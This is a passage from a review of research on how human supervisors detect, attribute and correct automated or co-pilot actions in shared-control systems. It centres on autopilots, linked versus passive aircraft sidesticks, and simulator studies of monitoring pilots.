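# How well human supervisors can see and correct automated actions in shared-control systems

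## What is there to see when control is shared?

In shared control, a human and another agent can both command the same system, together or in turn. The other agent may be an autopilot holding an airliner at its cruising altitude, a steering assistant in a car, or a second person at a duplicate set of controls. A supervisor is a person who watches the other party and may intervene. Much of a supervisor's value lies in catching wrong actions. How well they can do this depends partly on whether their own controls show what the other party is commanding, what the system does when both parties act at once, and how the system displays its mode. The mode is the state that determines what the automation is set to do and how it treats an input.

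Most of the research comes from aviation. Airliners have carried two pilots and an autopilot for decades, and flight recorders and accident investigations document much of what each did.

### Aircraft controls and crew roles

Pitch is the up-and-down rotation of an aircraft's nose, and the pilot controls it with the elevator, a hinged surface on the tail. According to *Flight Controls*, a chapter of a pilots' handbook from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), pulling the control column back tilts the elevator's rear edge up, so the airflow pushes the tail down and the nose rises. Holding the elevator there takes constant pressure on the column, and trim removes the need for it. On most jet airliners, a motor trims the aircraft by tilting the whole horizontal stabiliser, the larger tail surface that carries the elevator. If the stabiliser is far from its proper setting, its effect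 may be hard to counter with the elevator alone.

An autopilot moves the same surfaces through servo motors, to hold a height or heading or to follow a radio signal. An autothrottle does the equivalent for engine thrust. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's control sends electrical signals to computers, which work out how far to move each surface, so no cable or rod has to connect the control to the surfaces. Designers therefore no longer had to link the two pilots' controls. Uehara and Niedermeier, in *Influence of Coupled Sidesticks on the Pilot Monitoring's Awareness During Flare*, trace the change in airliners to the Airbus A320 of 1988, which has passive sidesticks. Each pilot has a small spring-held stick that stays still when the other pilot moves theirs.

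Airline crews divide the work between a flying pilot and a monitoring pilot. In *Roles and Responsibilities for Pilot Flying (PF) and Pilot Monitoring (PM)* (2015), the FAA advises airlines to have one pilot in each role at all times during the flight, and to let the two swap roles only by spoken agreement. The flying pilot manages the flight path, even when the autopilot is on. The monitoring pilot watches the aircraft and its systems, calls out deviations and intervenes if necessary. So when the autopilot is on, the flying pilot supervises it, and the monitoring pilot supervises both the autopilot and the flying pilot.

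*Embodied Supervision* (Gilbert, Krishnan and Gillespie, 2024) distinguishes supervisory control from control in which both parties act at once by whether the human can alter the automation's command. Under supervisory control, information passes only from the automation to the person, who can watch or take over but cannot change the command. Taking over suspends the supervisory role. Under haptic shared control, both act on the same control, as when a driver and a steering motor push on the same wheel. The driver feels the motor's force and can add to it or resist it, and the car follows the combined result. A pilot can switch from supervisory to shared control in a moment by pulling on the column without first disconnecting the autopilot.

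### One action through the control loop

On an approach to land, an autopilot can follow a radio beam that marks the descent path. If the aircraft sinks slightly below the beam, the autopilot raises the nose to regain it. This small correction passes through six points, and what a supervisor can see of it differs at each.

The autopilot's goal is the centre of the beam. A supervisor can check which approach the crew selected, but this shows only the goal the autopilot ought to have. If the selection is wrong or the radio signal is faulty, the autopilot will follow something else just as steadily. A human partner's goal is no easier to observe. *What is new with Artificial Intelligence?* (2022) points out that people acting together have no direct access to each other's intentions or motor commands and have to predict them.

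The mode determines which goal the autopilot follows. A display called the mode annunciator shows the mode's name almost immediately, so anyone who looks at it and knows what the name implies can identify the goal.

The command signal, here "elevator up", comes next and is the earliest physical sign of the correction. If the automation moves the pilots' controls as it gives commands, a supervisor can see or feel the command almost immediately. A passive sidestick gives no such sign, but a pilot can glance across at a colleague's hand, as one of the twelve pilots in Uehara and Niedermeier's simulator study reported sometimes doing.

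The actuator then moves the elevator, at whatever speed its machinery allows. The elevator is on the tail, where the pilots can't see it. Trim is a partial exception, because cockpits have an indicator for its position.

The aircraft responds later still. In large fly-by-wire airliners, Uehara and Niedermeier explain, the delay comes mainly from the time the flight computers take to process an input, and sometimes also from the limited speed of the actuators. Thrust can lag much further behind: FAA guidance for jet pilots warns that some engines may need up to ten seconds to go from idle to full power. Part of the lag has nothing to do with slow equipment. Gilbert and colleagues model the simplest case, in which the command sets a rate of change and the output is the running total, or integral, of the commands so far:

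y(t) = ∫ u(t) dt

where u is the command and y the output. If the command swings to and fro as a sine wave, the output swings too, but it reaches each peak a quarter of a cycle later (a lag of 90 degrees). A correction that repeats every four seconds would therefore show in the output one second late, even with perfect machinery. The height of a real aircraft lies at the end of several such steps. The elevator changes the rate at which the nose rotates, the nose angle builds up from that rate, the climb or descent follows the nose angle, and height accumulates last.

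Instruments can also add a delay. A conventional vertical speed indicator, which shows how fast the aircraft is climbing or descending, compares the current air pressure with the pressure in a chamber that leaks slowly. According to *Flight Instruments*, another chapter of the FAA handbook, the needle starts moving in the right direction immediately but takes six to nine seconds to settle on the correct figure. Some aircraft have an "instantaneous" version, which uses accelerometers to compensate for the lag.

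A delayed instrument reading contributed to a landing accident at New York's LaGuardia Airport in 1996, which the FAA describes in *Vertical Speed Indicator* (2008). An MD-88 airliner on final approach had been descending at about 700 feet per minute, and its descent began to steepen in the last 12 seconds. The monitoring pilot made the required call and read out 700, but that number was some seconds old. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) calculated that the true figure was about 1,200. The aircraft struck the approach lights and the end of the runway deck. The NTSB listed the flying pilot's misjudgement of the aircraft's position among the probable causes, and the lack of instantaneous vertical speed information as a contributing cause.

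However, an early sign is not necessarily a clear one. One of Uehara and Niedermeier's pilots agreed that pilots can perceive inputs first, then the aircraft's movement, then the instrument readings, but said they decide whether to take over by looking outside and at the instruments. Another preferred airspeed, pitch and height because these are measured, whereas stick movements need interpretation. For example, a sharp pull on the stick may be a mistake or the right response to a gust. Pilots can eventually tell which it was from the aircraft's path, but by then they have less room to correct a mistake.

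### Detection, attribution and correction

To prevent harm, a supervisor has to notice that something is wrong, identify which party caused it, and correct it in time. These tasks can fail separately, and a cue that helps with one may do little for another.

Failures are hardest to detect when they develop slowly. *Improving Flightcrew Awareness during Autopilot Operation*, an FAA policy statement first proposed in 1999, describes an airliner cruising at about 31,000 feet when its crew noticed failure lights for the navigation system. They checked their instruments and found the aircraft in a steep bank to the right. It lost nearly 10,000 feet and approached the speed of sound before they recovered. The NTSB opened an investigation in 1991 and found that an autopilot failure could roll the aircraft so gently that the crew would barely feel it.

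Automation can also hide a problem by compensating for it. As ice builds up on the wings, the autopilot makes larger and larger inputs to keep the flight path steady, and the crew, whose hands are off the controls, do not feel the handling deteriorate. A supervisor who watches only the flight path has very little to detect. When the autopilot reaches the limit of its authority, it disconnects and leaves the pilots with an aircraft that is out of trim and close to a stall. Regulators had accepted training and procedures, a dedicated warning, or the feel and sound of the aircraft as sources of crew awareness, but the FAA concluded from the accident record that feel and sound alone were not reliable enough.

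Supervisors need to know what caused a movement because the remedy depends on the cause. A pilot disconnects a faulty autopilot, takes control from a colleague who is making a mistake, and may do best to wait out a gust, but all three can make the nose lurch in the same way. The pilot who admitted to watching a colleague's hand explained that, with sticks that move independently, there was no way to know whether some of the aircraft's movements came from turbulence or from the other pilot. When both parties are acting at once, the supervisor's own input may also be the cause.

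For correction, time is the constraint, and the FAA's certification tests put figures on it. *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), its guidance on autopilots and autothrottles, divides a test of an autopilot failure into the moment the fault begins, the pilot's recognition of its effects, the reaction time and the recovery. For a sudden fault that drives a control hard over, recognition should not normally take less than one second. The test pilot must then wait before acting:

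| Phase of flight | Wait after recognition | Earliest start of recovery after a sudden fault |
|---|---|---|
| Climb, cruise, descent, holding | 3 seconds | about 4 seconds |
| Manoeuvring, approach | 1 second | about 2 seconds |
| Last part of landing, for example below 80 feet | none | about 1 second |

The last column adds the wait to the normal one-second minimum for recognition. These times are assumptions for testing equipment, and they presume a pilot who is as attentive as the phase of flight demands. A distracted crew could take far longer. The FAA expects pilots to recognize slow faults from a deviation on the instruments, and it accepts that in cruise they may not notice a sideways drift for a significant time unless the aircraft has a bank-angle alert.

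This scheme has no separate stage for attribution, although a real crew, unlike a test pilot, does not know beforehand that the autopilot is at fault. Movement of the control column or wheel is the earliest cue in the loop, but under the FAA guidance testers may not count it alone as the point of recognition. The pilot must also have another cue, such as the motion of the aircraft or an alert.

Researchers often call the knowledge a supervisor needs for these tasks situation awareness. Uehara and Niedermeier use Mica Endsley's definition, which has three levels. Perception is noticing the relevant elements, such as a colleague's pull on the stick. Comprehension is understanding what they mean, for instance that the pull is too strong for this stage of the landing. Projection is anticipating what will happen next, here that the nose will rise too high. The levels correspond loosely to the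 supervisor's tasks, since detection begins with perception, attribution needs comprehension, and timely correction usually depends on projection. Uehara and Niedermeier cite a study by Jones and Endsley in which the great majority of situation-awareness errors in aviation were errors of perception. That is some reason to ask what the equipment lets supervisors perceive before asking whether they reasoned well.

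### Human partners in place of machines

Many experiments on shared control have the weakness that the party being observed is a person. Sometimes this is intended, as when researchers study how one pilot monitors another. In other studies, the person stands in for automation. Gilbert and colleagues had a human operator steer a cursor while participants acted as supervisors of an automated system. Uehara and Niedermeier replayed landings a test pilot had flown earlier, so that every participant faced the same inputs. An engineer sat in the other seat and made the routine calls, but the recorded pilot could not answer questions or react to corrections.

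Such experiments can show whether seeing or feeling a command is useful. The command comes before the response whoever issues it, and if a participant spots an error sooner with a moving stick than with a still one, the movement helped. The experiments cannot show how people interpret what a machine is about to do.

There is evidence that people treat human and computer partners differently. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions*, a review, describes an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which a participant and a hidden partner could each press a key to sound a tone. The researchers measured intentional binding, the tendency to judge an action and its effect as closer together in time than they were, which psychologists use as an indirect sign that a person feels responsible for the effect. Binding appeared with a human partner, whoever participants believed had caused the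 tone, but disappeared with a computer partner, even when participants believed they had caused the tone themselves. The participant had in fact caused every tone, according to *Predictive Mechanisms Are Not Involved the Same Way during Human-Human vs. Human-Machine* (2017). Feeling agency over a single key press is a very different task from spotting a bad flare, but the experiment does suggest that belief about the partner changes how people process a joint action.

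Performance can also differ between human and robotic partners. In *Implementation of haptic communication in comanipulative tasks* (2016), people shared a control that moved along one axis and had to settle by feel which path to take. They did significantly better with a robotic partner than with a human one, even though the robot did worse alone than people did alone. The robot won only about a third of the conflicts, so its readiness to yield may explain part of the advantage. A robot with a different rule for yielding might have produced the opposite result, and neither result would follow from a study of human pairs.

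People who are physically coupled to a partner through a shared control may not consciously know whether that partner is human or artificial. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* (2026) cites several studies in which participants struggled to tell the difference, even when the artificial partner moved in a simple, mechanical way. Yet the paper's own measure of agency tracked the dynamics of the pair only when both partners were human.

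Gilbert and colleagues suspect that supervisors make sense of a command they feel by drawing on their own experience of giving such commands. If so, a test that uses a human operator in place of automation may overstate how useful the command is to supervisors. Automation may correct more quickly than a person, or in a pattern no person would produce, and supervisors would then have less experience to help them interpret the command.

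## Does access to the command signal help a supervisor?

A command comes before the movement it causes, so a supervisor who can observe it should tell sooner what the controlling party is aiming for. Gilbert and colleagues modelled how large this advantage could be and then tested it on ten people. The model shows a clear benefit, but the experiment gives it only limited support, and only when the supervisor feels the command rather than sees it.

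### The command in a simple model

Imagine a cursor that follows one of several moving targets on a screen, and a supervisor who has to work out which one. Let r be the position of the true target and y the position of the cursor. The controller, human or automatic, responds to the gap between them after a short delay τ:

u(t) = Kp [r(t − τ) − y(t − τ)]

The gain Kp sets how strongly the controller reacts to a gap of a given size. The command u is the cursor's speed, so the cursor's position is again the integral of u. Gilbert and colleagues took this controller from McRuer's crossover model, a long-established description of how people track moving targets. They set the gain to 4.3 per second and the delay to 0.14 seconds.

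A supervisor who sees only the cursor has to assume that it is on target, so their best estimate of r is simply y. A supervisor who also observes the command can divide it by Kp, which recovers the gap the controller was reacting to, and add that gap to the cursor's position:

r̂(t) = u(t)/Kp + y(t)

Replacing u with the controller's own equation gives:

r̂(t) = r(t − τ) + y(t) − y(t − τ)

The estimate is the goal's position 0.14 seconds ago plus the distance the cursor has moved since. It is exactly right if the goal and the cursor moved equally far in that time.

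If the goal moves steadily at 1 unit per second, the cursor must match that speed to keep up, so the command must equal 1. Because the command is 4.3 times the gap, the cursor settles 1/4.3, or about 0.23 units, behind the goal and stays there as long as the movement lasts. A supervisor who observes the command can calculate this gap as u/Kp and add it to the cursor's position to get the goal's position with no steady error.

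The estimate is less accurate when the goal changes abruptly. If a stationary goal jumps by 1 unit, the estimate stays the same for 0.14 seconds because the controller has not yet reacted. Then the command changes sharply and the estimate moves to the new goal when the cursor has barely started to move. Over the next 0.14 seconds, the estimate overshoots by up to 0.6 units because the controller is still responding to a gap that the cursor has begun to close. The supervisor therefore learns the direction of the change early but briefly overestimates its size.

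More generally, the error in the estimate equals the change in the controller's tracking error over the last 0.14 seconds, so the estimate is less accurate when the tracking error changes quickly, and a constant tracking error has no effect. If the goal moves back and forth as a sine wave, knowing the command gives a better estimate than the cursor alone only below about 1.2 cycles per second. Gilbert and colleagues simulated a goal whose motion was the sum of several sine waves, and found that knowing the command cut the typical (root-mean-square) error from 0.66 to 0.46, about 30%.

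All this assumes that the supervisor knows Kp. In the steady example, a supervisor who believed the gain was half its true value would add 0.47 units instead of 0.23, placing the goal as far ahead of its true position as the cursor is behind it. Overestimating the gain does less harm, because the correction is too small but still in the right direction. Practice with a control doesn't teach a supervisor the gain, because it shows how the system responds to commands, while the gain depends on who is giving them.

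The model also assumes that the supervisor reads the command without error or delay, and that the command is always proportional to the gap. Many real controllers are more complicated. For example, an autopilot that holds the elevator off-centre to balance a steady load gives a constant command even when there is no gap. An estimate of the goal is also useful only to a supervisor who knows what the goal should be.

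### The experiment with a felt command

The participant and the human operator who stood in for automation each sat at a monitor with an identical handle on a low-friction slide. A barrier hid each person's screen from the other. The operator's handle set the speed of a cursor, as in the model, and the operator used it to follow the one target on their screen. The participant saw the same cursor among three targets, coloured green, yellow and pink, and pressed a key to show which one the operator was following. The operator's target switched between paths only when the paths were close together and had similar speeds, so the cursor never made a jump that would reveal the switch.

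Each participant did this task under three conditions. When participants had no access to the command, their handle stayed still. When they could feel the command, a bar joined their handle to the operator's, and they rested a passive hand on their handle while the operator moved both. When they could only see the command, the bar stayed in place, but they kept their hand off the handle and watched it move. Participants wore headphones playing white noise, which masked the sound of the operator's handle.

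The researchers measured accuracy as the share of a 90-second trial in which the participant's choice matched the operator's target. They measured the delay as the time shift that best aligned the choices with the targets.

| Command | Mean accuracy | Mean delay | Operator's tracking error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not shown | 86.6% | 0.61 s | 1.15 |
| Seen | 84.7% | 0.56 s | 1.57 |
| Felt | 88.3% | 0.49 s | 1.45 |

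Participants were most accurate and quickest when they felt the command. The only significant difference between two conditions was that participants were more accurate when they felt the command than when they saw it, by about three seconds of correct identification in a 90-second trial. The overall test for an effect on accuracy barely passed the usual threshold (F = 3.56, where about 3.55 is needed), and the condition accounted for roughly 5% of the variation in scores. The felt command did not differ significantly from no command, which is the comparison that matters most to a designer deciding whether to show the command. Gilbert and colleagues report average delays but no significance result for them.

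Differences in the operator's performance complicate these comparisons. The operator tracked less accurately whenever the handles were joined, because the bar added mass to the handle and the participant's resting hand added some resistance. The operator's performance was strongly correlated with the participant's (0.87). Participants who felt the command had to interpret a less accurate operator than those who had no command, yet they scored slightly higher on average, so the experiment may understate the benefit of feeling the command. The one significant comparison, between the felt and seen commands, is biased the other way, because the operator's error was about 7% lower when participants felt the command.

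The moving handle was also a poor way to display the command visually. Participants had to watch it while following four moving objects on the monitor, and they said afterwards that they had ignored it or found it distracting. They had practised the task while feeling the handle move, but not while watching it. A marker next to the cursor, with some training, might have worked better. The result therefore favours feeling a moving handle over watching it, but does not show how touch compares with a well-designed visual display.

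### What a passive hand can sense

People who operate a control know their own command from two sources. One is proprioception, the sense of where the limbs are and how they are moving. The other is efference copy, a signal that the brain derives from its motor command and sends to its sensory areas. Many researchers prefer the broader term corollary discharge, because the signal need not be an exact copy and can start at several levels of the motor system (Whitford and Ford, 2026, *A primer on corollary discharges*). The signal carries a prediction of how the movement will feel, look or sound. When the sensation matches the prediction, the brain responds less, which helps people tell the effects of their own actions from outside events. For instance, the auditory cortex responds less when people speak than when they listen to a recording of the same sounds.

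A supervisor whose hand rests on a handle moved by automation has proprioception but no efference copy (an internal copy of a motor command), because they gave no command. This difference shows in brain activity. *Differential Effects of Self‐Initiated, Externally Triggered, and Passive Movements on Action‐Outcome Processing* reported larger responses to a movement's outcome when a device moved the participant's finger than when the participant moved it. But the lack of an efference copy may not make the hand's position harder to sense. In *Pointing to One's Moving Hand*, Darling, Wall and colleagues (2018) concluded that internal predictions based on efference copy do not contribute to the accuracy of proprioception.

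Two older experiments by Christopher Wickens and Colin Kessel suggest that operators detect failures faster when they are in control. Participants either steered a cursor after a moving target or monitored a simulated autopilot doing so, and pulled a trigger when they noticed a sudden change in how the cursor responded to commands. In Wickens and Kessel (1977), *The Effects of Participatory Mode and Task Workload on the Detection of Dynamic System Failures*, the same people did both jobs, and they detected failures faster but slightly less accurately when steering. In *The Internal Model*, Kessel and Wickens gave the two jobs to separate groups, and those who steered were both faster and more accurate. The researchers credited proprioception, because people who are steering can feel their hand moving differently as they adapt to the changed system.

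That explanation is plausible, but the comparison does not separate it from other differences between steering and supervising. Unlike a supervisor with a passive hand, people who steer have efference copy (an internal copy of their own motor commands) and can test a suspicion by making a deliberate input and watching what happens.

Kessel and Wickens also had one group steer for three days and then monitor the autopilot for three. This group detected failures better than people who had only ever monitored, but practice at monitoring gave little lasting help with steering. The first result fits Gilbert and colleagues' suggestion that supervisors draw on their experience as operators. However, the monitors in this study got no physical feedback, so the advantage of having steered first must have come from a better understanding of how the system behaved. That understanding would also help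 with a purely visual display.

### Competition for attention

Gilbert and colleagues partly attribute the poor results with the seen command to competition between two visual sources. For some tasks, but not all, evidence supports the common idea that touch avoids this competition. *Can Limitations of Visuospatial Attention Be Circumvented?* (Wahn and König, 2017) reviews experiments in which people did two tasks at once. When people tracked several moving objects by eye while locating a second signal, the tasks interfered equally whether they felt or saw that signal. Both tasks involved location, and such tasks seem to draw on one pool of attention that the senses share. But searching a display for a particular object requires people to recognise features as well as locations, and they searched faster while locating a touch than while locating something they saw.

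Following three targets and a cursor mostly depends on tracking location, and so does sensing where a handle has moved. On this evidence, a felt command in the experiment should have competed with the screen for attention about as much as a seen one. Feeling the command may still have helped, because participants could do it without looking away from the monitor. Wahn and König also note that people respond faster and more accurately when they get the same information through two senses, and that for simple signals this benefit remains even when attention is heavily loaded.

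A supervisor who reads instruments has to recognise what they show, so touch might relieve attention more in a cockpit than it did in this experiment. One of the reviewed studies gives some support for this. Pairs of people searched for an object on separate screens, and each received a signal showing where the other was looking. They found the object sooner when the signal came through a vibrating belt or headphones than when it appeared on a map on the screen. But touch also has drawbacks. In the experiment by Kessel and Wickens, a second task for the other hand impaired detection more in people who were steering than in those who were only watching.

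### Related work on coupled partners

Other experiments support the idea that people can infer a partner's goal by touch, although in these both people act at once. In *Physically interacting individuals estimate the partner's goal to enhance their movements* (Takagi, Ganesh and colleagues, 2017), pairs of people tracked the same randomly moving target while a computer-generated elastic band connected their hands. Each person saw the target and their own cursor but not their partner's. Both tracked better when connected than alone, even the more skilled one.

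The researchers compared this result with four models. If each person had only tracked the target while the band pulled on their hand, only the weaker partner would have improved. Following whichever hand was nearer the target, or aiming between the target and the partner's hand, would have made both people worse. Only one model predicted that both would improve. In it, each person infers the partner's target from the forces and combines it with what they see, much as the supervisor infers a goal from a command. The researchers then programmed a robot with this model, and 12 people improved with it as well, even when it tracked worse than they did. So people can benefit without a human partner, at least when the machine behaves much as a person would.

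*HaptiNet* (2026) compared people who played a tracking and catching game alone, with a partner they could only see, and with a partner whose forces they could also feel. Players scored higher and made smaller tracking errors when they could feel their partner's forces than in either other condition. Seeing the partner without feeling the forces made no significant difference. This matches the pattern in the supervision experiment, but the forces may have helped players physically as well as informing them.

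The experiment by Gilbert and colleagues appears to have no published replication. The same group later studied steering that both the driver and the automation can move. In *Human-Robot Shared Planning and Control Through Two-Way Haptic Communication*, Baez let drivers and automation negotiate their plans through a soft pad on the wheel. Others have tested linked sticks with pilots, but those pilots monitored another pilot's commands rather than an automated system's.

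Gilbert and colleagues planned to replace their operator with a motor, and expected stronger effects without human delays and errors. In their model, a shorter delay would make the estimate from the command more accurate, which supports that prediction. But automation with a higher gain would keep the cursor closer to its target, so a supervisor could identify the goal from the cursor alone and would have less need for the command.

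## Do linked controls help a monitoring pilot intervene in time?

Linked control columns let a monitoring pilot feel a colleague's commands, and passive sidesticks removed this cue. Researchers have used simulators to test whether linking sidesticks helps monitoring pilots catch bad landings and take-offs. In all these tests, participants watched another human fly, live or in a recording, and never an autopilot. Pilots consistently perceived a colleague's inputs better through linked sticks, but the results conflict on whether they then took over sooner.

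### Why Airbus left the sticks unlinked

In a Boeing 737, a rod joins the two control columns, and springs and cables connect them to the machinery that moves the control surfaces. Wolfert (2024), in *The Effects of Haptic Feedback on a Pilot Monitoring’s Performance*, explains that this arrangement also kept both pilots informed, because each column moved with the other and reflected the position of the surfaces.

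Airbus could have kept a mechanical link between the A320's two sticks, but according to Uehara and Niedermeier it wanted to avoid any single failure that could affect both. For example, if one stick jams, a rigid link jams the other too, unless the designers add a mechanism to separate them. A link would also have added friction, play and inertia. The small sticks themselves weighed less than columns, simplified maintenance and gave pilots a clearer view of the instruments.

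However, pilots had also used the link to communicate. In 1998, Field and Harris published a survey of airline pilots that covered four sources of information in the cockpit: touch, direct sight, peripheral vision, and hearing. The answers showed that the position of a conventional column helped pilots anticipate pitch and roll. Passive sidesticks remove the information from touch. In Wolfert's view, they also remove nearly all of what pilots could see in their peripheral vision, because each stick sits on the outer side of the cockpit and moves only a few degrees. But conventional and fly-by-wire aircraft differ in many other ways, including whether the autopilot moves the controls. The survey therefore shows which cues pilots valued, but not how much linked controls improve monitoring.

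Two early experiments isolated the effect of linking the controls, but neither measured how well a monitoring pilot notices errors. In 1987, Summers and colleagues timed how quickly the flying pilot responded when the monitoring pilot intervened to avoid a collision or abandon a landing. Responses were fastest with linked sticks, and pilots said the force they felt conveyed urgency. In 1995, Rees and Harris had 20 beginners fly approaches with linked or unlinked controls, and concluded that feeling the instructor's inputs helps trainees build skills.

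### Takeovers during recorded landings

Just before touchdown, the flying pilot raises the nose to slow the descent, a manoeuvre called the flare. Raising it too little causes a hard landing, and raising it too much may cause the tail to hit the runway. For their 2015 study, Uehara and Niedermeier chose five landings recorded by their test pilot: one normal landing, two with little or no flare and two in which the nose went too high.

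Each of the twelve pilots monitored all five landings twice, once with a linked stick and once with an unlinked one. The simulator had one active sidestick, whose motors can copy another stick's movement or push back on the pilot's hand. In the linked landings, the stick reproduced the recorded inputs. The researchers asked the pilots to rest a hand lightly on the stick and to take over only below 50 feet, either by moving the stick or by pressing a button.

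The pilots' ratings favoured the link. All twelve rated it at least "useful" for perceiving the flying pilot's inputs, and nine of them rated it "very useful" or "extremely useful". Eleven rated it at least useful for anticipating what the aircraft would do, and nine for deciding whether to take over. Eight rated the monitoring workload at least moderately better with the link.

The timing of their takeovers showed no such benefit. In 40 usable pairs, the same pilot took over from the same bad landing in both conditions. Pilots took over earlier with the linked stick in 21 pairs and later in 19, about what chance would produce. Uehara and Niedermeier explain that the pilots decided by the same rule in both conditions. They followed standard procedures, and when the nose went too high they generally waited for the pitch limit of 7.5 degrees. A pilot who waits for that limit will act at the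 same moment no matter how early they feel the pull that raises the nose.

Several pilots defended this reliance on what they could see. One instructor said that a moving stick gives a pilot more information to manage near the ground. Another thought the result of an input mattered more than the input itself, although he would still have chosen linked sticks. By contrast, the most experienced participant, an instructor with 25,000 flying hours, believed that linked sticks let a captain act before the aircraft leaves its path and would have prevented many hard landings.

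One test pilot found excessive pulls on the stick easier to notice than missing ones, and thought the link between the sticks made little difference in the hard landings. This is plausible, because a pilot who fails to flare does not move the stick, so the monitoring pilot has to notice that an expected movement has not happened.

None of the participants had experience with linked sidesticks, and several thought pilots would need training or practice to use the new cue well. The researchers considered twelve pilots too few for statistical analysis. The study therefore can't rule out a small gain in time, or a larger one among pilots who have learned to use the cue.

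### Takeovers from a live pilot

In Wolfert's study, twenty airline pilots sat, one at a time, beside a live flying pilot in an A320 simulator without motion. Four of the twenty had no experience of passive sidesticks. A former Boeing 777 captain and a retired A320 training captain shared the role of flying pilot and made errors on purpose.

Each participant monitored three flights with unlinked (passive) sticks and three with linked (active) sticks, which moved together. Each set contained one normal flight, one landing without a flare and one take-off in which the flying pilot pulled the stick fully back and held it there for ten seconds. Such a pull raises the nose so quickly that the tail hits the runway, which pilots call a tailstrike. Half the participants started with the linked sticks.

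| Outcome | Unlinked sticks | Linked sticks |
|---|---|---|
| No flare: monitoring pilot took control | 9 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| No flare: monitoring pilot gave a spoken warning | 3 of 20 | 15 of 20 |
| No flare: average time left before touchdown | 0.56 s | 1.68 s |
| No flare: landing exceeded the aircraft's limit of 2.6 g | 13 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Excessive pull: monitoring pilot took control | 9 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
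| Excessive pull: tail hit the runway | 16 of 20 | 6 of 20 |

According to the thesis abstract, pilots prevented 90% of hard landings with linked sticks and 10% with unlinked ones. The gap appears smaller in the detailed results. Pilots prevented 16 of 20 hard landings (80%) with linked sticks. With unlinked sticks, they took over nine times, but Wolfert classed five of those takeovers as incorrect, which leaves four successes (20%). For tailstrikes, the abstract and the detailed results both give 70% prevented with linked sticks and 20% with unlinked ones.

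Part of the difference may come from how pilots took control. Airbus sticks add the two pilots' inputs together unless one pilot presses a takeover button. In all five incorrect takeovers, an Airbus-trained pilot failed to press it, and two of the five also pushed the stick forward, which made the landing worse. The linked sticks had no working takeover button, so participants could not make this mistake with them.

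Counting attempts to take control, whether or not they succeeded, avoids most of this problem. In the landings without a flare, nine pilots tried to take control with both kinds of stick, seven only with the linked sticks, none only with the unlinked sticks, and four with neither. If the link had no effect, the seven pilots who tried with only one kind of stick would all favour the same kind in only about one in 64 such experiments. Spoken warnings, which need no button either, rose from three with the unlinked sticks to 15 with the linked ones. With linked sticks, pilots who gave a warning and then took control typically spoke nearly a second beforehand, which gave the flying pilot a brief chance to correct the error. The link therefore seems to have helped pilots notice the error, as well as making it easier to take over.

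The average times before touchdown are less informative than they seem. They cover all 20 pilots and appear to count those who never took control as having no time left, so they partly reflect the difference in the number of takeovers.

Pilots also took control more smoothly with the linked sticks. Among the nine who took over in both landings, the largest backward movement averaged 64% of the stick's range with the link and 88% without it. Six of the nine pulled the unlinked stick all the way back. Some of these takeovers made the aircraft float along the runway, and in one case an engine hit the ground. One of Uehara and Niedermeier's instructors had predicted smoother takeovers, because a linked stick is already in the commanded position when the second pilot takes over.

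### Why the two experiments disagree

Wolfert describes the earlier study as having found faster takeovers, but that study found no clear effect on their timing. A difference between the two experiments may explain their results. Uehara and Niedermeier's participants knew that the flying pilot was a recording, and they took over in both landings of every usable pair, so only the timing could vary. Wolfert's participants first had to decide whether to overrule an experienced captain sitting next to them. Linked controls may do more to prompt a hesitant pilot to act than to speed up one who is already waiting for a limit to be reached.

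Wolfert's results also suggest that a missing flare is not too hard to feel. The flying pilot stopped controlling the aircraft at 50 feet, so the main cue from the linked stick was that it stopped moving. Participants had felt the stick move throughout a manually flown approach and may have noticed when it stopped.

Both experiments probably overstate how often pilots would intervene on an ordinary flight. Four of Wolfert's six flights contained an error, and there were only two kinds of error, so every participant had met both by the halfway point. This familiarity should not favour either kind of stick, because half the participants began with each. But it means the participants were expecting trouble, which a crew on a routine flight has little reason to do.

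A 21st participant, a close friend of the flying pilot, trusted him so much that they never intervened, even with linked sticks, and Wolfert excluded them. The exclusion hardly changes the comparison, but pilots often have good reason to trust each other, and feeling a colleague's input does not help a monitoring pilot who assumes it is right.

The tailstrike result also depends on extra time that Wolfert built into the test. In trials, the tail usually hit the runway 2.42 seconds after the start of the pull, which Wolfert considered too soon for a monitoring pilot to intervene properly. Starting the manoeuvre 20 knots slower extended this to 3.4 seconds. Successful takeovers with linked sticks came after 2.4 seconds on average, so at the normal speed a typical takeover would have come just as the tail hit the runway. A gentler pull would leave more time but would also be harder to recognise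 as an error.

The simulator's lack of motion may also have biased the results towards the linked sticks. In a real aircraft, pilots can feel the nose rise or the descent continue, which might alert them even if the stick stayed still. The captains who made the errors also knew which sticks they were using. Wolfert checked whether they had flown the manoeuvres alike with both kinds of stick, and found no significant difference in descent speed before landing or in how fast the nose rose during the first 2.4 seconds of the take-off. But when a participant pushed against an excessive pull, the captain would have felt it through the linked stick, and how readily he gave way could have affected the outcome.

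Participants reported less workload with the linked sticks. On a 100-point scale, their average rating fell from 45 to 37 for the landings without a flare and from 51 to 41 for the excessive pulls. The total score for perceived situation awareness did not differ significantly for either error, although the abstract reports higher awareness with the linked sticks. Only parts of the awareness questionnaire differed significantly, such as spare mental capacity during the landings.

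### Helicopter instructors

Ratings show what pilots think they noticed. Sampaio's *Electronic Coupled Active Sidesticks in Dual Pilot Helicopters for Instructional Flights* describes a German Aerospace Center test of what they could report. Four pilots acted as instructors in a helicopter simulator while another pilot played the student. At random moments the simulation froze, the displays went blank, and the instructors answered questions about the flight.

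The instructors correctly answered 14 of 15 questions about the student's control inputs with linked sticks and six of 15 with unlinked ones. Across all questions, they scored 78 out of 92 with linked sticks and 63 with unlinked ones. Sampaio reports both differences as statistically significant, but the test assumes the answers are independent, although only four people gave them. Still, scores improved most on the questions the link should help with most, which supports the view that pilots learn about inputs by feeling them. One of the test pilots called it "almost impossible to monitor control input without coupled controls".

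Wolfert also describes a 2023 helicopter simulator study by Berger and colleagues, in which one pilot handed control to another. Pilots preferred linked sticks and rated them higher for awareness and predictability. Neither helicopter study measured whether the link led pilots to intervene sooner.

Conventional helicopters already have mechanically linked controls, and the link has its own risks. In accident reports that Sampaio cites, interference with the controls is the second most frequent contributing factor when helicopters go out of control during instruction. Sampaio therefore also tested ways to separate the sticks when an instructor has to overrule a student.

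### Accident rates

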